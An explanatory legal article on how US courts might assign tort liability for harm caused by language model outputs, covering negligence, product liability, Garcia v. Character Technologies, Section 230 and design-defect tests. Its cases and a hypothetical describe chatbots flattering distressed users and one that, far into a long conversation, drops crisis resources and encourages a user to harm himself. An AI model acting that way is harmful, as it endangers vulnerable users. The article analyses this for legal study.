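# Liability for harmful outputs of general-purpose language models: how courts might judge whether a release was reasonably safe

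## What must someone prove to hold a language model's maker liable?

A general-purpose language model is a program that produces text in reply to almost any request, whether for code, medical information or companionship. When its output contributes to a death, an injury or a financial loss, the person harmed or their family may sue the provider, the company that trained and released the model. They may also sue a deployer, a business that builds its own service on a provider's model. In the United States, such suits fall mainly under tort law, which lets courts order one party to pay another for wrongful harm. American courts have begun to hear the first of these cases, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerns a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, and a series of suits against OpenAI.

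The plaintiff (the person who sues) can bring two main kinds of claim. A negligence claim requires proof that the harm resulted from a failure to take reasonable care. A strict product liability claim requires proof that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the seller was careless. In either case, the argument soon turns to the choices the provider made while building and releasing the model.

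### How a provider builds and releases a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn input text into output text. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that in pre-training, engineers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and choose an architecture, the plan that organizes the weights. The weights start out more or less random. The program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of one) with the actual token, and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction is slightly closer. It repeats this until the predictions are reliable.

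A pretrained model can continue a text and do little else. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Annotators write examples of good answers, and the provider adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the provider also trains a second model on people's judgments of answers, then adjusts the first so that its answers score higher. The same methods teach the model to refuse some requests, such as those for advice on making weapons. The provider therefore makes a choice about safety when it decides which answers to reward. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list sycophancy among the habits that models inherit from training. A sycophantic model tends to agree with or flatter the user, even when the user is wrong or in danger.

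Refusal training is one safeguard, meaning a measure that lowers the chance of harmful output. A provider can add others outside the model's weights by writing a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every conversation), filtering outputs, checking users' ages and monitoring conversations for signs of trouble. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers layering such measures across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. Before release, the provider can also test how often the model produces harmful output, and must then decide what rate to accept.

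Release is the decision to make a model available, with the safeguards and access rules it has at that time. In a closed release, the provider keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface. The provider can keep monitoring for problems, change the model, suspend a user or direct someone in distress to help. In an open release, the provider posts the weights for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan points out that people with modest technical skill can then train the safeguards away, and that the provider can no longer correct a flaw it discovers later. But open weights also allow outside researchers to do safety work they otherwise could not. Providers can also choose an intermediate arrangement, such as giving the weights only to trusted researchers or widening access in steps. A closed release does not guarantee safety, because safety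 training can weaken during a long conversation.

The same prompt can produce different answers because the model gives each possible next token a probability, and the surrounding software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *T* the software picks it with a probability proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*). Suppose a reply can open with only two words, one that leads to a refusal (score 2) and one that leads to a harmful answer (score 1). The software picks the harmful opening about 27% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 3% of the time at 0.3. At zero, it always picks the word with the higher score. Earlier messages, the system prompt and any update to the model also affect the reply by changing the scores.

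*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an experiment on how randomness in generating answers affects refusals. It covered 876 harmful requests, four models, four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the software's random draws), for 70,080 answers in all. Another model sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and compliance. Refusals of the same request were inconsistent. The models tested were small, with 7 to 12 billion weights, and the rates may well differ for large commercial ones. Still, a transcript shows only what a model did once, so a plaintiff may also need to show how often it would do the same.

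### Negligence and the Hand formula

According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The plaintiff has to show that each of the four elements of negligence is more likely true than not.

The plaintiff must first prove duty, meaning that the provider owed them reasonable care. Courts readily find a duty where conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury, but they find one for purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A user defrauded by a chatbot therefore has a weaker starting position than one who is physically injured. The second element is breach, which means that the provider failed to take reasonable care. The third is causation, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the two are linked closely enough for responsibility to be fair.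 Showing that the conversation contributed to the harm is not enough, because the plaintiff must show that the precaution the provider left out would have prevented it. Finally, the plaintiff must prove an actual injury, because carelessness alone does not support a claim.

The best-known account of breach is Judge Learned Hand's, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, six barges broke loose in New York harbor soon after two men from a tug readjusted mooring lines there. One barge, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. It sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose, and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether the owner was careless in leaving the barge unattended.

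Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

If an accident has a yearly chance of one in a thousand and would cost $2 million, *P* × *L* is $2,000 a year. Reasonable care then requires a measure that would prevent the accident for $1,500 a year, but not one that costs $3,000. Hand used no figures. He observed that the danger rises in a storm or a crowded harbor, but also that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

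### Why product liability became strict

Negligence can be hard to prove against a manufacturer because the evidence of carelessness is usually inside the factory. Gladys Escola, a California waitress, was putting Coca-Cola bottles into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. She could not point to a specific careless act by the bottler, but a jury awarded her $2,900, according to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound*, a history of the case. The California Supreme Court upheld the award in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Chief Justice Gibson's majority opinion relied on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer negligence if the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury and such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence.

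Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted a different rule. He argued that a manufacturer can anticipate some hazards and guard against others in ways the public cannot. It can also insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers, whereas a single injury may ruin the person who suffers it. And the injured person cannot rebut the manufacturer's evidence about its production process. He thought that juries applying *res ipsa loquitur* were already coming close to imposing liability without fault, and that courts should impose it openly.

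Nineteen years later, Traynor (1963) wrote for a unanimous court in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc*. William Greenman was turning a piece of wood on a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, when the wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. His experts testified that the machine's screws were inadequate and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident. The court upheld a $65,000 verdict. It ruled that a manufacturer is strictly liable when it markets a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect injures someone. The rule was meant to make manufacturers bear the cost of such injuries, instead of people "powerless to protect themselves".

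In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of legal scholars, judges and practicing lawyers, set out a rule for defective products in section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a casebook for law students, reproduces the text. Under this rule, a commercial seller is liable for physical harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". The product must have reached the user without substantial change.

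A Restatement is the American Law Institute's attempt to put judge-made law into the form of rules. The Institute (2025) says its Restatements are primarily for courts and reflect the law as it stands or as a court "might appropriately" state it, so a Restatement can include new rules. Section 402A rested on a handful of recent cases, as Arnold notes in *Rethinking Design Defect Law*, but nearly every jurisdiction quickly adopted it. No Restatement binds a court that has not adopted it. Still, courts in every US jurisdiction rely on or cite them, Balganesh writes in *Relying on Restatements* (2022), and the Institute had counted more than 210,000 judicial citations by July 2019.

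The Institute's Third Restatement on products, from 1998, supersedes section 402A in the Institute's own view, though a state that adopted the older section keeps it until its own courts or legislature say otherwise. The newer text divides defects into three kinds:

- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly fitted bolt in one truck.
- A **design defect** is a flaw in the plan, present in every copy. Under the Third Restatement, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design, a feasible and safer way of making the product, would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.
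- A **warning defect**, or failure to warn, consists in leaving out reasonable warnings or instructions that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

For a language model, a corrupted file that switched off one customer's output filter might count as a manufacturing defect. A training method that caused every copy to flatter users in a crisis would raise a question of defective design, and failure to disclose a known tendency to fail in long conversations would raise a question of inadequate warning. Ramakrishnan doubts that even egregious misbehavior by a model is a manufacturing defect, which would leave most claims to the other two categories. Strict liability is less strict there than its name suggests because, as Gabison and Xian observe, a court that compares a design with its alternatives is doing something close to a negligence inquiry. These categories also apply only if a model is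 a product, which courts have not settled.

### What each stage of a lawsuit decides

A civil suit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations and legal claims. The provider will usually respond with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early; the similar step in California state courts is a demurrer. The judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy if they were, so a plaintiff who survives this step has not yet proved anything about the model or the company. The judge can also dismiss some claims and let others proceed. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* (2026) reports that in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a suit over addictive social media features, the judge removed the product liability claims on demurrer. The negligence claim went to a jury, which found against Meta and YouTube in March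 2026.

Discovery follows, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. This may be the first time a plaintiff sees the provider's internal test results. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The judge grants it if the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters and the law favors that side. A refusal means only that a reasonable jury could go either way.

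At trial, the judge rules on the law, and in most damages suits a jury decides the facts. The verdict binds the parties but sets no precedent, so another jury can hear similar evidence about the same model and reach a different verdict. The loser may ask for a new trial, as Yuba Power did without success, and may appeal. Appeal judges look for legal errors and ordinarily accept the facts found at trial. Their published rulings bind lower courts in the same system.

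A court can overturn a verdict because the jury instructions misstated the law, as happened in *Ford v. Ledesma*, a Texas case in the CALI chapter. A driver blamed a manufacturing defect for the crash of his new truck, and the jury sided with him 11 to 1 and awarded $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the instructions had not required jurors to find that the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. The jurors might therefore have based their verdict on the truck's design, and Texas law requires proof of a safer alternative for a design claim. The court did not find that the truck was free of defects. Many suits never reach a verdict because the parties settle, as those in *Garcia* agreed to do in January 2026, and a settlement does not decide any question of law.

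### Why the state matters

Tort law is mostly state law and varies from state to state, as Open Casebook's *Restatement (Second) of Torts on Risk-Utility Balancing* notes. Federal courts that hear these claims generally apply state law too, and if a state's highest court has not decided an issue, they have to predict how it would rule.

Differences between states' tests for a defective design can decide a case. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its avoidable dangers outweigh the benefits of designing it that way. About half of the states have dropped or restricted the consumer-expectations test in favor of risk-utility, according to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024). California recognizes both. Alabama's Supreme Court took a different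 approach in a 1976 opinion, available on Justia. It allowed a complaint in the language of section 402A to survive a motion to dismiss without any allegation of negligence, but kept fault as the basis of liability.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, Neil, 26, uses a chat model that a provider, Alder, offers to the public through an app. He has accepted terms of use stating that the model is no substitute for professional care. Over three weeks he writes to it about losing his job and, increasingly, about wanting to harm himself. The model gives him the number of a crisis line several times. On the last night, far into a long conversation, it stops giving him the number and encourages him to harm himself. None of Alder's safeguards ends the conversation. Neil injures himself badly but survives.

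A rival company, Birch, offers a model of similar ability at a similar price. Neil's lawyers enter his side of the conversation into Birch's model twenty times. In seventeen runs the model stops the conversation and directs the user to help, and in three it carries on. Neil sues Alder for negligence and for a design defect in its model.

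## Is a language model a product, and can speech law block the claim?

In the hypothetical case, Neil's design-defect claim against Alder requires a product, because strict liability applies to sellers of products, while services fall under negligence law. Alder will probably reply that it sold him no product, since he opened an app and read messages that a computer in a data center generated for him alone.

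Alder can also raise two defenses from federal law, and either could defeat both claims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the power of courts, as well as legislatures, to penalize speech.

### What counts as a product

Section 402A of the Second Restatement does not define "product". Its commentary gives only examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Section 19 of the Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Land, electricity and other things can also qualify if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property. Services do not qualify, even when a business sells them.

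Software is hard to classify because it is intangible, yet companies sell identical copies of it to millions of people. In November 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed the Restatement's commentary on software in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, issued in litigation over teenagers and social media. The Restatement's drafters took no position on software. They noted that scholars had long urged courts to treat it as a product, and that courts could borrow from sales law, which treats mass-marketed software as goods and software written for one customer as a service. The court was not persuaded that sales law helped, because the plaintiffs had cited only cases from the 1980s about much simpler programs.

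Language models would fall on both sides of that division. Weights that Alder posts for anyone to download resemble a mass-market program, while a model it adapts for a single hospital resembles a custom one. In a closed release like the one Neil used, the customer never receives a copy. Legislatures can settle the matter, as the European Union has done for software and some American bills would do for AI.

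In some states, classifying the model as a product would not help Neil. Both sides in the social media litigation agreed that Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia do not allow strict product liability claims, and that Ohio allows product claims only for tangible things.

### Charts, books and games

Courts faced a similar problem with printed information. The publisher Jeppesen sells charts that pilots use to land in poor visibility, and after several crashes litigants argued that a chart was a defective product. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted this argument about a Las Vegas chart with two views of the approach that seemed to share a scale but did not. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court upheld strict liability even though the error came from a landing procedure that the government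 had designed.

A California appeals court agreed in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen* (1985), as the Los Angeles County Superior Court recounted in *Social Media Cases* (2023). The chart in that case left out the highest ground near the airport. The trial judge had not let the jury consider strict liability, believing that a product had to be dangerous in its composition, as explosives are. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that although a sheet of paper may be harmless in itself, few things on sale have more lethal potential than a landing chart with such an omission.

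By contrast, two federal appeals courts ruled that the content of books, games and other media was not a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom enthusiasts became severely ill after relying on a reference book to identify wild species. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the printed book might be a product but that the ideas in it were not. It distinguished the charts as technical tools, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), parents sued the makers of violent games, films and websites after a 14-year-old killed classmates at school. The Sixth Circuit ruled that the content communicated by the cartridges, cassettes and internet transmissions was not tangible enough to be a product.

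The Third Circuit extended this reasoning to a statistical model in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020). New Jersey courts used the model to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial, and a released man killed the plaintiff's son. The court ruled that the model was not a product, partly because nobody distributed it commercially and partly because information, guidance and recommendations are not products. The opinion is not binding precedent. The first reason would not apply to a model that a provider sells to the public, but the second might.

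A language model can serve the same purpose as the chart or the mushroom book. Someone who asks it for a drug dose may act on the number much as a pilot acts on an altitude, while someone who asks it about grief gets something closer to a book. The chart cases are also weak authority, because the Third Restatement's commentary disapproves of them and prefers to treat a false chart as a misrepresentation on which the user may properly rely.

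A plaintiff can avoid this problem by challenging the program rather than the information it produces. In *Hardin v. PDX* (2014), a California case that the Los Angeles County Superior Court also discusses, a patient went blind after taking a drug. Software had let the pharmacy shorten the drug's warnings, and the most serious one was missing. The patient argued that the program itself was defective, whatever the status of the information it produced. The appeals court let the claim continue without deciding whether the program was a product.

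### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the same distinction to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), when she ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The company's app, Character A.I., lets users exchange messages with characters, some of which other users have made. Garcia alleged that Sewell, who was 14, began using the app in April 2023 and grew attached to a character based on a television series. According to her, he spent more time alone, quit a school team, and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the character.

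Conway started from the rule that courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products. She then turned to *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting its drivers. A Florida trial court had treated the app as a product because the claim arose from the app's design and not from any ideas it conveyed.

Conway sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way. Sexual messages and remarks about suicide were content. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, did not let users exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering and appearing to type. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". The app was therefore a product for claims that arose from its defects "rather than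 ideas or expressions within the app".

The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this line between design and expression illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The objection is weak for an age check, which happens before the user types anything. It is much stronger for habits of expression such as stuttering and flattery, which consist of words, though Conway counted the stutter as design. The training that shapes a general-purpose model's answers is a large part of its design. Neil's lawyers could describe the same fault as a defective training method or as a harmful message, and under Conway's approach the description might decide whether his product claim survives.

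**Google as the maker of a component.** The founders of Character Technologies developed a language model called LaMDA while at Google. In 2021 Google declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left to start their own company. Google later supplied that company with computing services, and in August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

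Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective and harmful. Conway ruled that Google would not be a component maker merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA. But she let the claim proceed because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors.

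Goldman fears that this reasoning could make any provider strictly liable for whatever others build on its model. The alleged facts were unusual, since few providers have previously employed the founders of a company that deploys their model. But a claim that the component itself was defective does not require such a close relationship. Suppose a deployer builds a companion app on Alder's model, and the model's own tendency to encourage distressed users leads to an injury. The injured person could sue Alder without showing that Alder helped design the app.

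Conway also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. Google employees had researched the dangers of the company's models, and Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew of the wrong. Goldman replies that evidence of later fixes, which a judge cannot consider on a motion to dismiss, might defeat the inference.

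**Duty.** Florida law ordinarily makes one person responsible for preventing another's suicide only if they have taken custody or control of that person, as a hospital does. Conway relied on a broader rule instead of extending that duty. Under the broader rule, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take care. In her view, the defendants had created such a risk "by releasing Character A.I. to the public". On that reasoning, releasing its model would give Alder a duty to Neil, whether or not the model is a product.

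The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because users had a right to receive the characters' messages. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor do for young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared the chats to video games and social media, which the Supreme Court has protected, but Conway thought it never explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive.

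Conway drew on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which asked whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice when they let a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she did not rule that it was unprotected.

Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact to find conduct outrageous enough for this claim. The conduct was also directed at the son, and his mother was not present.

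A party in federal court usually cannot appeal before a final judgment unless the judge allows it. Character Technologies did not get an early appeal, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order and no jury heard the evidence. The order does not bind any other judge, even in the same district. It also applies Florida law, which Florida's courts have final authority to interpret. Lawyers can cite it elsewhere only for its reasoning.

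### What the social media cases add

Two judges in California had already disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In state court, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled in October 2023 that they are not. The Los Angeles County Superior Court was handling suits by young people who said that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addicted them and damaged their mental health. Kuhl gave three reasons:

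- **The platforms are not like tangible goods.** Courts created strict liability for mass-produced objects with hidden dangers, sold to people who often had no direct dealings with the manufacturer. A platform deals directly with its users and adapts to each of them. The plaintiffs also alleged that the companies had built in the harmful features on purpose.
- **The tests for defective design assume a static thing with a known function.** Everyone expects a lawn mower to cut grass. A grandmother may want a platform only for pictures of her grandchildren, while a business wants customers and a teenager wants comments on her photographs.
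- **The complaint was really about the companies' conduct.** Kuhl thought that negligence was better suited to judging it.

The point about function applies even more strongly to a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything. The comparison with tangible goods is less clear. Providers do not usually intend their models to produce text that encourages self-harm, and may not know that they will, so the danger can be hidden, as were the dangers that strict liability was meant to address. In an open release, everyone also receives the same weights from a company that may never deal with them again.

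Kuhl let the negligence claim go ahead. She compared the platforms to the scooter rental company in *Hacala v. Bird Rides* (2023), where a pedestrian tripped over a badly parked scooter at twilight. The company could locate its scooters through its app but had failed to remove the badly parked ones, and the appeals court found that it owed the pedestrian a duty of care. A provider that can monitor conversations in a closed release is in a somewhat similar position.

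A month later, in the federal litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide whether a platform as a whole is a product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California instead took the challenged features one at a time. It first removed the claims that Section 230 or the First Amendment barred, then asked whether each remaining feature resembled a tangible product or was closer to ideas and expression. Some of its rulings on the design claims were:

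| Challenged feature | Did Section 230 bar the claim? | Could the feature count as a product? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks and parental controls | No | Yes, like the locks on medicine bottles |
| No tools for users to limit their own time | No | Yes, like timers and alarms |
| Obstacles to deleting an account | No | Yes, since deletion has nothing to do with content |
| Filters that alter a user's appearance | No | Yes, since the claim concerns the tool and not the picture |
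| No labels on filtered images | No | Yes, though this was a closer question |
| Endless feeds | Yes | Not decided |
| Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers | Yes | Not decided |
| Algorithms that promote addictive use | Yes | Not decided |

Such fine distinctions are hard to apply consistently. The order lists default limits on session length both among the claims that Section 230 bars and among the features that count as products. The method also requires a physical counterpart for each feature. A cutoff for long conversations is easy to compare to a timer, but refusal training has no obvious equivalent.

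A plaintiff won despite Kuhl's ruling on product status. K.G.M., a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, sued for negligence and negligent failure to warn. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Kuhl refused to end the case before trial. She found evidence that "infinite scroll", a feed with no end, had itself harmed K.G.M., and left the jury to decide whether design or content was the cause.

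The March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube came to $6 million. A Los Angeles judge declined to overturn it in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that both companies were appealing by mid-July. The appeal could produce a higher court ruling on how far the speech defenses protect a design, which *Garcia* never produced.

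In August 2026 Meta also settled with 47 states, a week into a federal trial before Gonzalez Rogers. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, stronger age checks and no push notifications during school hours. *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) gives the sum as up to $17.1 billion.

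The states had accused Meta of hiding addictive features from the public and collecting children's data without parental consent, so the settlement offers little guidance on product liability. But it brought changes that a design suit might not have, because Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred design claims over the timing of notifications about other users' posts.

### Section 230 when the model writes the text

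Section 230 applies when the defendant provides an online service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information, and someone else provided that information. Congress wanted services to be able to remove some offensive posts without becoming liable for all the others. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), for example, a man died of an overdose after buying drugs from another user of a message board. The Ninth Circuit protected the site even though its algorithm had recommended the board to him.

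In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. Many users believed that the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles an hour, and young people died in a crash above that speed while one of them had the filter open. Their parents could sue because, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains, Snap had made the filter itself and could have designed a safer product without changing anything its users posted. Gonzalez Rogers cited *Lemmon* when she ruled that Section 230 did not bar the claims about appearance-altering filters or about notifications of the companies' own content.

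The Third Circuit went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl died after attempting a dangerous challenge she had seen in a video. Another user made the video, but TikTok's algorithm recommended it to her. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Dyroff*, so the outcome of a similar case may depend on where the plaintiff sues.

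Neil may not need either decision, because nobody outside Alder wrote the message that encouraged him. Under Section 230, anyone even partly responsible for creating information counts as a provider of that information. Alder could answer that its model learned to write from other people's text, and that Neil's messages prompted the reply.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) suggests that a developer could not escape liability by arguing that a model's replies are the user's content. The court held that a housing website was protected for what users typed into a blank comments box, but not for questions it wrote and required them to answer, on matters such as sex and sexual orientation. A model's replies are not the user's words, even if the chat window resembles the comments box.

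Alder would have a better argument if its model had only quoted a web page, or if another user had shaped the character Neil was talking to. Character A.I. lets users name and describe custom characters. According to Garcia's complaint, these characters still rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. Conway's order does not discuss Section 230.

### The First Amendment and the design of a model

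If a plaintiff argues that the output is the provider's own, and so falls outside Section 230, the provider can respond that the output is its own protected speech. The defendants in *Garcia* relied instead on their users' right to receive messages. Goldman points out that this let them avoid identifying the speaker, so they could still deny being publishers in a defamation suit. Goldman also thinks Conway was plainly wrong to doubt that the output was speech, because stringing words together is speech, and that she could have questioned only whose speech it was.

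Even if Goldman is right, treating the output as speech would not automatically defeat Neil's claim. The Los Angeles County Superior Court contrasts two California cases on speech and physical harm. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station's prize contest sent listeners racing through city streets, and someone died in a crash. The state's supreme court held the station liable and rejected its First Amendment defense. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a family blamed song lyrics for a suicide. The appeals court rejected the claim because the family could not show that the musicians intended to cause listeners' imminent suicide or that the music was likely to cause it.

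Plaintiffs in the social media cases tried to avoid this problem by suing over design. Their critics reply that a design suit regulates speech indirectly, since a company that must pay damages for a feature will change how it presents speech. Goldman cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois judge rejected claims that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive. The judge thought "addictive" was just another way of saying that Roblox's interactive features were engaging, and that speech does not lose protection because it is effective.

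Goldman adds that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on sexually explicit websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected the indirect-regulation argument in K.G.M.'s case. She reasoned that features such as infinite scroll affect users whatever they are viewing, so a claim about those features does not target a publisher's choice of material. Neil could use this reasoning for the missing limit on long conversations, because a jury can assess that omission without judging any particular message. It would help him less with the claim that Alder trained a model to encourage people in crisis, because that harm depends on what the model wrote.

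He would have to rely on cases like *Weirum* for that claim. *McCollum* concerned music released to the general public, whereas Alder's model replied to one man who had told it he wanted to hurt himself. Alder would answer that nobody at the company intended the reply or knew of it before Neil read it.

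## When is a model's design defective?

If a court accepts that Alder's model is a product, Neil still has to prove that its design was defective, and his injury alone does not prove that. States differ on when to apply the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test, which side carries the burden of proof, and whether the plaintiff has to propose a safer design.

### How California combines the two tests

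California's rule comes from the California Supreme Court's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). In August 1970, Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a building site in Santa Cruz. He was lifting lumber on sloping ground when his coworkers, thinking the load was tipping, shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a piece of falling lumber hit him. His experts blamed, among other things, the loader's lack of outriggers (arms that brace a machine against the ground), a roll bar and seat belts. The defense experts said that no competing loader of similar height had outriggers, and that a seat belt would have made it harder to get out in an emergency. The jury found for the defendants by 10 votes to 2.

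The California Supreme Court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had told jurors that the loader had to be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". The court held that a design is defective if it fails either of two tests. Under the first, the plaintiff must prove that the product performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the second, the plaintiff need only prove that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had.

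The court shifted the burden because the manufacturer usually holds the technical evidence about alternatives. If that evidence is evenly balanced, the manufacturer loses. The jury also judges the design in hindsight, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still be liable. Alder could therefore lose in California over a danger that nobody had noticed when it released the model.

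The California Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994). Terri Soule's Camaro collided with another car. A front wheel collapsed, the floor crumpled beneath the pedals, and she broke both ankles. A jury instructed on both tests awarded her $1.65 million. The court ruled that the jury should not have received the consumer-expectations instruction, because ordinary drivers do not know how a car's frame should behave in a particular kind of collision. It reserved that test for cases in which users' everyday experience shows that a design did not meet their minimum assumptions about safety, as when a car explodes while idling at a stoplight. In these cases, experts may not testify about what consumers expect, and the manufacturer may not defend the design by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks.

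Soule kept her award because the mistake had probably not affected the result. Both sides had spent the trial arguing about risks and benefits, including those of the Ford Mustang's different frame. Under *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a model instruction for California juries, the judge now decides first whether the consumer-expectations test can apply, and may leave a doubtful case to the jury.

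### Must the plaintiff propose a safer design?

The Third Restatement's rule for design defects, section 2(b), puts a heavier burden on the plaintiff, who must prove both a foreseeable risk and a reasonable alternative design. The jury can consider the alternative's effect on cost, maintenance and consumer choice, as well as any expectations that the seller's marketing created.

The exceptions to the alternative-design requirement are narrow, as the Connecticut Supreme Court explained in *Bifolck v. Philip Morris, Inc.* (2016). A plaintiff may not need to show an alternative design if the product is extremely dangerous and has almost no use. The Restatement's example is a novelty cigar that explodes in the smoker's face. A general-purpose model has far too many uses to qualify. Another exception lets a jury infer a defect from a malfunction, which also matters for negligence.

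In *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool Co* (1997), the Connecticut Supreme Court had already refused to require plaintiffs to prove an alternative design. Shipyard workers had suffered permanent damage to the nerves and blood vessels of their hands after years of using vibrating air-powered tools. They did offer evidence of alternatives. One engineer had wrapped the defendants' grinders in foam rubber and a metal sleeve, which cut the vibration by 35 to 60 percent. But the court held that a plaintiff "may, rather than must, prove" an alternative. It reasoned that a strict requirement would force plaintiffs to hire experts even when jurors could infer the defect, and would protect a product too dangerous to sell if nobody could make it safer.

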